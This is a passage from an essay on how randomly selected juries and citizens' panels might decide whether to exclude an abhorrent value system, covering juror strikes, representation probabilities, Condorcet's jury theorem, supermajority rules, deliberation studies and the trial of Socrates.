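The reasoning in *Lockhart* would make it easy to strike the adherents, because their beliefs define them as a group, but it would make it just as easy to strike people with any other value system. The argument from duty doesn't apply here. A court could ask an Arkansas juror whether she would apply the state's sentencing law, but an adherent who votes against exclusion breaks no rule until there is an agreed law defining what is too abhorrent.

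The obvious remedy is to give both sides the same powers. Suppose a venire of 40 has 4 adherents, 12 firm opponents and 24 undecided people. One advocate argues for exclusion and another against it, and both can tell which group each person belongs to. After the strikes, a panel of 12 is drawn at random from those who remain.

| Rule | Left in the venire: adherents / opponents / undecided | Average panel of 12 |
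|---|---|---|
| No strikes | 4 / 12 / 24 | 1.2 / 3.6 / 7.2 |
| Remove adherents only | 0 / 12 / 24 | 0 / 4 / 8 |
| 4 peremptory strikes each | 0 / 8 / 24 | 0 / 3 / 9 |
| 12 peremptory strikes each | 0 / 0 / 16 | 0 / 0 / 12 |
| Remove both camps for cause | 0 / 0 / 24 | 0 / 0 / 12 |

Giving each side the same number of strikes favours the larger camp. With four strikes each, the advocates can remove all the adherents but only a third of the opponents. With twelve each, they can remove both camps, but the advocate for exclusion has eight strikes left. He can use them on the undecided people who seem most open to the other side, so the 16 who remain will lean towards his side.

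Removing both firm supporters and firm opponents for cause avoids that. The Supreme Court moved some way towards this symmetry in *Morgan v. Illinois* (1992), which let defendants remove jurors who would automatically vote for death after any capital conviction. Removing both groups might work reasonably well for a doctrine on which people are divided. But it would work very badly for the value systems with the weakest claim to a share, such as one that considers slavery good. Almost everyone in the jury pool would firmly oppose that system, so striking its opponents would leave the decision to the few people with no settled view on slavery.

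Another option is to divide the task between two panels. Arkansas could have used one jury for guilt and another for the sentence, so that opponents of the death penalty could sit on the first, but the Court accepted the state's preference for a single jury. In an exclusion decision, a panel that included adherents could establish what a doctrine teaches and how its followers behave, and a second panel without adherents could decide whether to exclude it. This would help if the doctrine's enemies were misrepresenting it, but not if everyone agreed on the facts and disagreed about whether they were abhorrent.

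A narrower rule that removes people for their connections but not their beliefs seems better to me than any of these. Courts already apply something like it.

The organisers would remove the leaders and paid staff of the accused group, anyone with a personal quarrel with it, and anyone who refuses to hear the evidence. Ordinary adherents and opponents of the group would stay. Climate Assembly UK similarly barred politicians and party employees.

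Jurors would still have personal stakes, but the organisers could reduce them for a group's opponents. If an excluded group's share went into a reserve that benefited none of the other value systems, opponents would gain nothing by voting to exclude. The group's adherents would still stand to lose everything, so they would probably vote as a bloc. In the example, an average panel would include only one or two of them, too few to decide much unless the voting threshold is close to unanimity.

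Keeping biased jurors might also improve the other members' judgment. Anwar and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Samuel Sommers, in which mock juries considered a rape case with a Black defendant. Racially mixed juries deliberated longer and discussed more of the facts than all-white ones, and their white members were less likely to favour conviction even before the discussion began. This evidence concerns race, and a panel might react quite differently to a member who defends slavery, whose presence could make the others either more careful or angrier.

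Somebody would still have to rule on the strikes. In a criminal trial the judge does this, but an exclusion decision has no judge whom all sides accept. A second group drawn by lot could rule on them, but it would come from the same pool, so in the example about three in ten of its members would be firm opponents of the people whose seats they were deciding.

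## What a random sample does to majorities and minorities

How reliably a random panel's decisions reflect the prejudices of its pool depends on the panel's size and the number of votes needed for a decision. Both effects are easy to calculate for an idealised draw in which everyone is equally likely to be chosen, everyone chosen agrees to serve (unlike in real citizens' assemblies), nobody is removed from the panel by challenge, and members vote on the opinions they arrived with.

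### When a small group has nobody on the panel

If a group makes up a share *p* of a large pool, each seat goes to someone outside the group with probability 1 − *p*. A panel of *n* people therefore has nobody from the group with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Group's share of the pool | Absent from a panel of 12 | Absent from a panel of 100 | Absent from a panel of 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 90.5% | 60.6% |
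| 1% | 88.6% | 36.6% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 54.0% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 28.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The formula slightly overstates the risk of missing a group when the panel is a sizeable part of the pool. If Athens drew 501 jurors from its 6,000, it would miss a group of 60 men about 0.5% of the time, not the 0.7% the formula gives, because each juror drawn from outside the group raises the group's share of the remaining pool.

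*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes that a draw with equal chances is proportional only "ex ante", before anyone knows the result. A sect with 1% of the pool can expect 0.12 seats on a jury of 12, so it gets a seat in about one draw out of nine. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of its members, a panel would need 299 people, or 2,995 for a sect with 0.1% of the pool. An absent sect can't correct a false account of its doctrine during the discussion. Even when present, a small sect has little voting power. The 1% sect would have about five seats on a panel of 501, where a majority is 251.

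*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a random panel must be for its range of opinions to match the population's. The required size grows with 1/ε², where ε is the accepted error, so halving the error takes four times as many people. It grows only slowly with the number of different opinions that have to match, and it does not depend on the population's size. A hundred people can represent India about as accurately as they can represent Iceland. If 60% of the pool holds an opinion, the share on the panel will typically be off by about 14 percentage points with 12 members, 5 points with 100 and 2 points with 501. The traditional jury size of 12 did not come from such calculations. The paper repeats a story that a Welsh king chose it in 725 to match the number of apostles.

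### When most of the pool is prejudiced

Accuracy is a mixed blessing if the population is wrong. Suppose 60% of the pool would exclude a harmless value system out of prejudice. The probability that exactly *k* of the *n* panel members vote to exclude it is

C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above half gives the probability that a simple majority excludes the value system. It is 67% for a panel of 12, 97% for a panel of 100 and more than 99.99% for a panel of 501.

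Ties account for part of the difference. A panel of 12 splits six to six about 18% of the time, and a tie leaves the value system in. A panel of 13 cannot tie and would exclude it 77% of the time. The rest of the difference comes from size, as in the simulated elections of Genoa's large council. A larger panel is more likely to include the system's adherents, but also more likely to outvote them.

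### Condorcet's jury theorem

This may seem to contradict the common belief that larger groups make better decisions. The classic argument for that belief is a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, gives a modern statement of it. A group votes by simple majority between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem has two assumptions:

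- Every member has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- Whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

The majority's chance of being right then rises as the group grows (if the number of members stays odd) and approaches certainty. When each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 77% of the time in a group of 13 and 98% of the time in a group of 101.

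The calculation is the same as for the prejudiced pool, except that there the 60% were wrong. Adding people makes the verdict more reliable only when they are more likely to be right than wrong. *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules* (Fey, 2001) includes the reverse case in its statement of the theorem. If each member is right less than half the time, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero as the group grows.

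A lottery avoids one problem for the theorem. If an organiser appoints judges from best to worst, each addition lowers their average chance of being right, and a larger panel can do worse than a smaller one. A larger random panel is drawn from the same pool, so the expected average stays the same. But a lottery does not raise that average above one half. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that the theorem's conclusion is very unlikely to hold unless there is specific evidence that the voters are competent. That evidence would be hard to find for an exclusion decision. A panel of Athenian citizens would almost certainly have found slavery acceptable, whether it had 12 members or 1,000.

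The theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on how the panel reaches its decision. People who think that calling a doctrine abhorrent only expresses an attitude will deny that there is such an answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that a standard constructed by society would be enough, provided it exists before the panel meets. They think the real problem in politics is often that the question is ambiguous. "Too abhorrent" could mean that a doctrine's beliefs are evil or that its followers would harm others if they had the resources. If half the panel answers one question and half answers the other, their combined vote may not answer either accurately.

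Independence is at least as hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but they may still have gone to the same schools, read the same newspapers and heard the same misleading witness. Suppose that on three questions out of four, 60% of the pool is right, but on the fourth, which touches a common prejudice, only 40% is. A randomly chosen person is then right 55% of the time. If errors were independent, a panel of 101 would be right about 84% of the time and a panel of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. Because people tend to be wrong on the same questions, the actual figures are 74% and 75%. A larger panel matches the pool's majority more reliably, but that majority is wrong on a quarter of the questions.

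One influential person can do even more damage. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each member copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose that everyone on a panel of 101, including the leader, would be right 60% of the time on their own, and that each of the others has a 30% chance of copying the leader. When the leader is right, the majority is almost always right too. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right only 42% of the time, and the majority is right in about 4% of cases. Overall, the majority is right 62% of the time, barely more often than one person alone. By the theorem, it would be right 98% of the time if members judged independently. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors and systematic biases can even reverse the majority's advantage.

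### What a higher threshold prevents, and what it lets through

A *supermajority* is a voting threshold above one half. Requiring a supermajority of the panel to exclude a value system can protect a harmless system from a prejudiced majority, but it can also protect an abhorrent one. The table below compares the harmless system that 60% of the pool would exclude with an abhorrent one that 90% rightly reject.

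| Panel and rule | Votes needed to exclude | Harmless system wrongly excluded | Abhorrent system wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, simple majority | 7 | 67% | 0.05% |
| 12, two thirds | 8 | 44% | 0.4% |
| 12, unanimity | 12 | 0.2% | 72% |
| 100, simple majority | 51 | 97% | under 0.01% |
| 100, two thirds | 67 | 9% | under 0.01% |
| 100, unanimity | 100 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

If 60% of the population is prejudiced against a system, requiring all 12 jurors to agree before excluding it almost eliminates wrongful exclusion, because the chance that all 12 share the prejudice is 0.6¹², or about 0.002. But the same rule lets a single supporter save an abhorrent system. If 10% of the population would admit such a system, a jury of 12 has about a 72% chance of including at least one of them.

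A two-thirds rule on a panel of 100 works much better, because two thirds lies between 60% and 90%. Fey proved that a large enough panel almost always reaches the right decision when its members' average accuracy is above the required share of votes, and almost never does when it is below. The same reasoning applies to votes for exclusion, whether they are right or wrong. A larger panel therefore helps once the threshold is in the right place. Going from 100 to 501 members would cut wrongful exclusion under the two-thirds rule from 9% to about 0.1%. When average accuracy is close to the threshold, though, the panel has to be very large. In Fey's example, 100 voters who are each right 67.3% of the time reach a correct two-thirds verdict only 57.5% of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

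Nobody can set the threshold by looking up how many people reject harmless systems and how many reject abhorrent ones. Under any threshold, prejudiced objectors count as much as perceptive ones. If 90% of the pool despised a harmless sect, the two-thirds rule would exclude it almost every time. If 60% rejected an abhorrent system and the rest admired it, the same rule would let it in 91% of the time.

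The better rule also depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose panels judge as many harmless systems as abhorrent ones, with the levels of support in the table. Unanimity among 12 is then better than a two-thirds majority of 100 only if wrongly excluding a system is at least eight times as bad as wrongly admitting one. That might be true of a doctrine whose followers would keep to themselves, but it seems very unlikely for one whose followers want to create sentient beings in order to punish them.

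Unanimity may also protect less than the table suggests. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss jurors who want the right verdict and therefore vote as though their own vote will decide it. Under unanimity, a doubtful juror's vote matters only if the other 11 have all voted to exclude. If she started out thinking both verdicts equally likely, and thinks each juror is independently right 60% of the time, those 11 votes should make her about 98% sure that exclusion is right despite her own doubts, so she votes to exclude. If several jurors reason this way, the vote can be unanimous despite their doubts. Many real jurors probably just say what they think, but those who defer to the others would make unanimity easier to reach.

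Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, calculate what a vote proves if Condorcet's assumptions hold and both verdicts start out equally likely. The evidence depends on the margin of votes, not on the proportion. To reach a confidence of *c* when each member is right with probability *p*, the margin has to be greater than

log(1/c − 1) / log(1/p − 1).

With 60% accuracy and 95% confidence, which is roughly their standard for "beyond a reasonable doubt", the formula gives 7.3, so the panel needs a margin of eight votes. A result of 10 to 2 would meet this standard, but so would 54 to 46. That is hard to accept for a decision that takes away a group's share of the future, because even a large margin can't make up for doubts about whether the pool is competent to judge the question. A panel of 100 drawn from the prejudiced pool would on average vote 60 to 40 for exclusion,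 and the formula would convert this margin of 20 into 99.97% confidence in the wrong answer.

Discussion changes all of these figures because members no longer vote independently on the opinions they brought. If a discussion raised each member's probability of voting to exclude the harmless system from 60% to 70%, the chance of getting 67 votes out of 100 would rise from 9% to 78%. If it lowered the probability to 50%, that chance would fall below 0.1%. A supermajority requirement therefore protects strongly against prejudices that members bring with them, but fairly weakly against somebody who can win over another tenth of the panel.

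### Who wins when nobody has enough votes

An ordinary supermajority rule protects the default, which is whatever happens if the vote falls short. If excluding a value system requires 67 votes out of 100, the default is admission. The rule could instead require 67 votes to admit a value system, which would make exclusion the default.

Suppose 60% of the pool would admit a harmless system. If exclusion needs 67 votes, the panel will exclude the system less than once in a million draws. If admission needs 67 votes, the system will be shut out 91% of the time, despite its majority support. Whoever writes the default into the rules before the lottery starts can therefore affect the outcome far more than someone who changes the size of the panel.

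Goodin and List consider such a default arbitrary unless someone can justify it. In criminal trials, the presumption of innocence is a good justification. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* defends supermajorities for public spending by arguing that special interests push spending up and a higher threshold corrects for this. A similar argument supports admission as the default in exclusion decisions, because the other value systems may gain from every exclusion. But people who fear what an abhorrent system would do to its victims could reply that the victims have no votes on the panel and that this default makes them bear the risk. Each side can therefore cite a principle for the default that favours it.

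Requiring 67 votes for either result might avoid the problem, but with the prejudiced pool the vote would then end without a decision about 91% of the time. Goodin and List prove that no voting rule can at once give minorities a veto, treat both options alike, and avoid deadlock whenever one option has more votes than the other. Simple majority rule gives minorities no veto, an ordinary supermajority rule treats the options unequally, and requiring a supermajority for either result allows deadlock.

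Deadlock also benefits some groups. In Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections, candidates needed the support of more than half of all registered voters, and low turnout left many seats empty. Goodin and List note that this favoured the Communist Party and the old Soviet elite. If the organisers put a disputed share of the future into a trust until a later panel reached 67 votes, the value system's adherents would be excluded for as long as that took.

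Goodin and List's example of a mild drug suggests a more promising approach. The state approves the drug if it is 90% certain that it works, bans it if it is 90% certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it without official approval. A panel could similarly give a disputed value system a restricted share, perhaps one that its followers could live on but not use to create new beings. A wrong decision in either direction would then do less harm. However, somebody would have to design the restrictions, and harsh enough restrictions would amount to exclusion.

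The number of votes required for a verdict can be set to deprive a minority of influence. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled on Louisiana's practice of letting juries convict by 10 votes to 2. According to the UNC School of Government's *Ramos v. Louisiana and the Jim Crow Origins of Nonunanimous Juries*, the Court found that the delegates who drafted the rule had studied racial demographics and meant to make Black jurors' service meaningless. If a minority makes up 10% of the pool and votes together, it can block a conviction on 72% of juries under unanimity, because it needs only one seat. Under the 10-to-2 rule it needs three seats, which it gets on only 11% of juries.

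The same threshold can have an innocent purpose. England also allows convictions by 10 to 2, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed that Louisiana's rule had racist origins, accepted that neutral principles could justify a rule of this kind. According to an American Law Institute summary, he cited the institute's 1930 model code as one example of support for non-unanimous verdicts. The text of such a rule would not show its purpose. The organisers of an exclusion decision could at least publish, for each threshold they considered, how often each group would be large enough to block a verdict.

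## Deliberation and the influence of organisers

A few days of discussion can change more than enough minds to overcome a two-thirds rule. At an event in Dallas in September 2019, the share of Republican participants who wanted the United States to take fewer refugees fell from 65% on arrival to 34% when they left three days later. These percentages don't show whether the participants shed a prejudice or someone led them to a conclusion.

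### From the briefing to the vote

Drawn panels differ in detail, but most go through five stages:

1. **Briefing.** Organisers send members written material on the options and the arguments for and against them.
2. **Witnesses.** Experts and campaigners speak to the whole panel and answer questions.
3. **Small groups.** Members talk at tables of roughly 5 to 15, usually with a moderator who keeps to the agenda and makes sure everyone can speak.
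4. **Drafting.** Members, or staff working from their notes, turn the discussion into proposals.
5. **Vote.** Members accept or reject the proposals, normally in secret.

Much of the best evidence comes from Deliberative Polling, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Members fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after the event, so researchers can measure how each person's opinions changed. Members don't draft a text or make a decision together, so they don't have to agree with each other.

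### Dallas and Colorado

The Dallas event, "America in One Room", was a Deliberative Poll. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how 526 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Each voter stayed in the same group of about 13 people throughout. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at home. A nonpartisan committee and specialists with opposing views had checked the briefing for balance, and the moderators had learned to hide their opinions.

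Members rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 as extremely polarised, meaning that at least 15% of each party were at opposite ends of the scale and a majority of each party was on the same side as its most extreme members. The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26. On 20 the change was significant compared with the control group, counting one proposal where both parties ended up in favour. The table shows four of the 26.

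| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

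People who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so this is less impressive than it sounds, but they also moved significantly more than similar people in the control group. Members also came to like their opponents better, with Democrats' average rating of Republicans rising from 19 to 33 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rising from 20 to 35.

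In every row of the table, both parties moved in the same direction, and where the gap narrowed, it was because one party moved further. A slanted briefing could have produced the same pattern. The best evidence against a general slant is that members moved left on four of the five topics but right on the economy, where Democrats became less supportive of several of their own party's proposals. The material may still have been slanted on a particular topic.

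The Colorado experiment had the opposite result. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie recruited 63 citizens from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Small groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. On all three issues, liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative.

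The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the experimenters, explains such results with his "law of group polarization". People in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they adjust their opinions to keep up with those around them. In Dallas the groups were mixed, the briefing supplied arguments that a group might have missed, and nobody had to reveal a final opinion. The Colorado groups were like-minded and tried to reach a joint decision, without a weekend of expert panels. The two events differed in so many ways that we cannot tell which differences mattered by comparing them.

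### Mixed tables, moderators and balanced information

In *Deliberation and polarization*, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 studies from political science, psychology and other fields. Discussions designed on the principles of deliberative democracy generally reduced polarisation, while looser ones more often increased it. Mixed groups and trained facilitators were both associated with less polarisation. But few of the studies measured how well people had deliberated, and few could separate one possible cause from another. Caluwaerts and colleagues also warn that journals may prefer positive results.

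Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for polarisation in 21 Deliberative Polls, with 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured polarisation as

(average after − average before) × S,

where S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore scores 0.1, and one that goes from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1. They found a faint tendency towards moderation. Nor did groups generally move towards the initial views of their male, richer or better-educated members. These findings are reassuring, though Fishkin is one of the researchers, and the measure has a quirk: a group that goes from 0.6 to 0.1 counts as moderating even though it ends up more extreme.

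More recent work also casts doubt on Sunstein's law of group polarization. Kim (2026), in *The law of group polarization revisited*, classified the arguments in transcripts of an online deliberation among young Americans. Fewer than half of 453 combinations of group and issue polarised, and lopsided opinion within a group did not predict one-sided arguments. If groups had drifted at random, about half of the combinations would have polarised, so the law seems to have had little effect there. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2021), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization*, randomly assigned people to groups to discuss US fiscal policy and also found changes of opinion that did not fit the law.

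Like-minded groups do not always polarise. In *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) had like-minded and mixed groups decide how to split real money between themselves and a refugee organisation. Discussion moderated people's preferences, contrary to what the researchers had expected. A preprint, *Deliberation and Polarization*, appears to describe the same experiment and reports 216 participants. However, it is easier to compromise on how to split a sum of money than on a yes-or-no question about a doctrine.

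These findings are encouraging for disputes in which both sides have many supporters, but they are less relevant to shared bias. Fishkin and colleagues expected discussion to narrow the gap only where the parties started far apart, and among the 21 less polarised proposals in Dallas, the parties moved significantly closer on just five. If 90% of a pool despises a harmless sect, about a quarter of randomly filled tables of 13 will have nobody who disagrees (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). These tables will resemble the Colorado groups by chance. Moderators can read out the sect's arguments, but nobody at the table will defend them.

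### Changed minds and good reasons

The gap between two sides can narrow because people reconsidered or because they merely conformed. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tried to distinguish the two using Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of people before and after the discussion. Ignoring ties, τ equals the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. Four people form six pairs, so if one pair swaps, τ is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. If everybody moves two points to the right, no pair swaps and τ is 1.

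They applied this to two online polls held with Meta, the owner of Facebook, which had 6,342 and 1,529 participants. People who deliberated changed places more than the control group did on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. Opinions in the control group consistently converged, though its members did nothing but answer the survey twice. Without a control group, researchers could easily attribute that convergence to discussion.

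Changing places shows that people did not all drift together, but it doesn't show that they had good reasons. To look for reasons, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from a third event, with 617 participants from American colleges in 116 groups. Groups moved further towards a proposal when their members had spoken up for it, and the link was stronger when speakers justified their position. New information made no comparable difference. Because the coding scheme counted examples and anecdotes as justification, the same pattern would appear if people were responding to vivid stories, which an organiser can supply, rather than to better arguments.

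Some arguments may also have an advantage unrelated to their quality. For *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens. Juries systematically awarded more money than their median member had favoured before the discussion, apparently because arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When jurors rated how severe a punishment should be, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. A panel that starts out angry at a doctrine might therefore end up angrier. The experiment did not test this, but an exclusion decision is closer to punishment than to fiscal policy.

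The new opinions may not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of the Dallas participants in July 2020. Their answers on immigration, combined into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), averaged 4.34 before the weekend, 3.17 just after it and 4.01 ten months later. Compared with the control group, the participants appear to show no lasting change in their policy views. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation is supposed to record what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that members afterwards went home to one-sided news and an ugly election campaign. That is a fair defence of advice on next year's budget, but permanently excluding a value system is different, because most of the panel might regret it within a year. The organisers could at least hold a second vote some months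 after the first and exclude a value system only if both votes supported it.

### Abortion in Ireland and assisted dying in France

Governments have asked randomly selected panels to advise on divisive moral questions. Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 members and a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, as chair. At the time, the Eighth Amendment to the constitution gave a foetus a right to life equal to the woman's, and abortion was legal only when her life was at risk. Members spent five weekends on the subject between November 2016 and April 2017, and then voted. In the first ballot, 87% opposed keeping the amendment unchanged. In the next, 56% preferred to amend or replace it, and 44% preferred to delete it. In a later ballot, 64% said that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons.

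A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters agreed to replace the amendment with a clause that lets parliament regulate abortion. The resulting law permits abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy.

Anti-abortion campaigners accused the assembly of bias. The referendum result is some evidence against this, because if the programme had misled the 99 members, their vote would probably have differed more from that of an electorate that had just been through a full public campaign. However, the two votes were on different questions, and voters knew what the assembly had recommended.

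France's convention on the end of life had 184 members, who met for nine long weekends from December 2022 to April 2023. The prime minister asked them whether the existing rules suited the situations that dying people face. About 76% supported allowing assisted suicide, euthanasia or both, but they disagreed about which to allow and for whom. The government introduced a bill in 2024, but it lapsed when President Macron dissolved the National Assembly that June. In May 2025 the new Assembly passed a revised bill at first reading, by 305 votes to 199.

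Under a two-thirds rule, the French members' vote for help to die would have passed and the Irish members' vote for unrestricted abortion would have narrowly failed. In both countries a sizeable minority still disagreed after months of evidence, which suggests that neither programme simply wore down resistance. These totals can't show how many people changed their minds, because there is no earlier vote or control group to compare them with.

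A study of an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality deals with that problem better, because it compared members with volunteers who had not been selected and with a sample of the population (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025). Taking part made members better informed and brought them closer together on specific tax proposals, notably an allowance of €1 million. But people can compromise on the size of a tax allowance more easily than on abortion, where someone who believes it is killing has no obvious halfway point to move to.

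The Irish and French panels only gave advice. Politicians chose the question, and an organiser who had steered either panel would still have needed voters or legislators to accept its answer.

### How organisers can capture a panel

The political theorists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick (2021), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, doubt that a lottery keeps powerful interests away from decisions. Even when members are drawn fairly, agenda-setters, staff and witnesses can capture the body. Members arrive with little knowledge of the subject and no staff of their own, and they leave when the job is done. The agenda-setters, staff and witnesses know more and often stay for the next panel, so lobbyists have good reason to cultivate them. Bagg has the same worry about legislatures chosen by lot.

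The ballot paper alone can be enough. Suppose a panel of 100 decides by simple majority whether a value system gets a full share, a restricted share or nothing:

- 40 members prefer a full share, then a restricted one.
- 35 prefer exclusion, then a restricted share.
- 25 prefer a restricted share, then exclusion.

A restricted share would beat a full share by 60 votes to 40, and would beat exclusion by 65 to 35. If whoever writes the ballot leaves out the restricted option, exclusion beats a full share by 60 to 40, without anyone having lied to the members or put pressure on them.

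Members are poorly placed to notice when organisers steer them by leaving out arguments or witnesses. In Dallas, more than 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. A questionnaire like that can reveal an overbearing moderator, but members cannot report omissions they don't know about. The committee that checks the briefing is supposed to notice these gaps, so the choice of committee is worth contesting.

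One way to test for organisers' influence would be to draw two panels of 100 from the same pool and have rival organisers run them. Chance alone would typically make their votes differ by about 7 percentage points. A gap of 20 points would be strong evidence that the programmes had influenced the result, though it would not show which organiser was responsible. Matching results would be evidence against steering by either organiser, but both panels could still have arrived with the same prejudice.

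High stakes may also make the discussion worse. *Deliberative Reason and the Effect of Minipublic Configurations*, a meta-analysis, links weaker reasoning in panels drawn by lot to voting, strategic involvement by stakeholders, and a high impact on the final decision. An exclusion panel would have all three features. The link may not be causal, since governments may give more power to panels on subjects that are harder to discuss. Still, most of the encouraging experiments involved people who had nothing to gain or lose from their answers.

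### Exclusion as oversight or lawmaking

Bagg proposes to address capture with narrow oversight panels, each of which would rule on one disputed official decision and then disband. The question would be settled before the panel's members were drawn, leaving staff little to shape. A randomly selected legislature, by contrast, has to choose among thousands of possible topics and compromises, which somebody must prepare. Each side in a panel's case could also bring its own witnesses and challenge the other side's. A lobbyist who captured a panel would gain only one ruling, because different people would decide the next case.

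Bagg's case for narrow tasks is convincing as far as it goes, but a panel that can only rule on the question in front of it can't object that the question is the wrong one. Whoever decides which cases reach the panels keeps some of the power that Bagg wants to take away. Letting anyone with a stake bring a case would help, but it would also bring in many weak cases.

An exclusion decision could borrow the format of a trial fairly easily. Supporters of the accused value system could name an advocate and call witnesses, and so could those who want to exclude it. The people whom the value system would harm might not exist yet, so somebody would have to appoint an advocate for them. The larger difference is that a captured exclusion panel could take away a group's future for good, whereas a captured oversight panel might let one bad contract through.

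The other difficulty is that "too abhorrent" is undefined. A panel that has to define the term itself is making law through a trial, so all the warnings about agenda-setters and staff apply to it.

An exclusion decision would become more like oversight if the parties had already agreed on a list of specific grounds. For example, a panel could decide from a group's writings and conduct whether it intends to create sentient beings in order to punish them. Advocates could dispute the evidence, and organisers would have much less room to steer the panel. Anyone who wanted to influence exclusions would then gain most from controlling what goes on the list.

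If randomly selected citizens were to write the list of grounds, three panels with rival organisers would be better than one panel with one set of staff. Each panel would consider every proposed ground, and only those that all three approved would go on the list. Suppose a slanted programme gives each panel a 20% chance of approving a ground it should reject. If the programmes are slanted independently, all three panels make that mistake less than 1% of the time. The list would also miss some sound grounds. If each panel approves a sound ground 90% of the time, all three do so only 73% of the time.

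## Random panels as judges of intolerable doctrines

Athenian law made impiety a crime but seems never to have defined it, so each jury decided what it covered. In 399 BC a jury of about 500 citizens, chosen by lot, convicted the philosopher Socrates of impiety and sentenced him to death. His trial is probably the closest historical precedent for letting randomly selected people decide which beliefs a society will not tolerate.

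### The trial of Socrates

Meletus brought the charge, with support from the politician Anytus and the orator Lycon. They accused Socrates of not recognising the city's gods, introducing new divine beings and corrupting the young. The jurors heard both sides and voted on the same day, without discussing the case among themselves. Plato, a follower of Socrates who attended the trial, wrote a version of the defence speech in his *Apology*. In it, Socrates says he would have gone free if 30 votes had changed sides. A tie meant acquittal, so the vote to convict was about 280 to 220.

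The law set no penalty for impiety, so the jurors then chose between the two sides' proposals. Meletus asked for death. Socrates first suggested free meals for life at public expense, then a fine of 100 drachmas, and finally 3,000 drachmas, which his friends offered to guarantee. Diogenes Laertius, a biographer who lived about six centuries later, writes that 80 more jurors voted for death than had voted to convict, which would make the vote about 360 to 140. If he is right, at least 80 jurors voted for death minutes after voting to acquit, perhaps because Socrates' first suggestion had insulted them. In the *Apology*, Socrates says he might have persuaded the jurors if Athens, like other cities, took several days over a capital case.

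The lottery worked as intended, and the conviction reflected what the jury pool thought of Socrates that day. An unlucky draw is not a good explanation, because two juries of 500 from the same pool would typically differ by about 16 votes, and a second jury would have needed 30 fewer votes for guilt to acquit him. If the first jury was a fair sample, a second one that heard the same speeches would have convicted him about 97% of the time.

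Historians still disagree about whether the jurors punished Socrates for his ideas or his politics. Critias, a former associate of his, had been a leader of the Thirty, an oligarchy that killed about 1,500 people in 404 and 403 BC. Alcibiades, another associate, had gone over to Sparta during the Peloponnesian War. An amnesty prevented most prosecutions for acts committed under the Thirty, so an accuser with a political grievance would have needed a different charge. In 345 BC the orator Aeschines told a jury that Athens had executed Socrates for teaching Critias. Xenophon, a follower of Socrates, reports an accusation that Socrates made young men despise the constitution by calling it foolish to choose officials by lot, when nobody would choose a ship's pilot that way.

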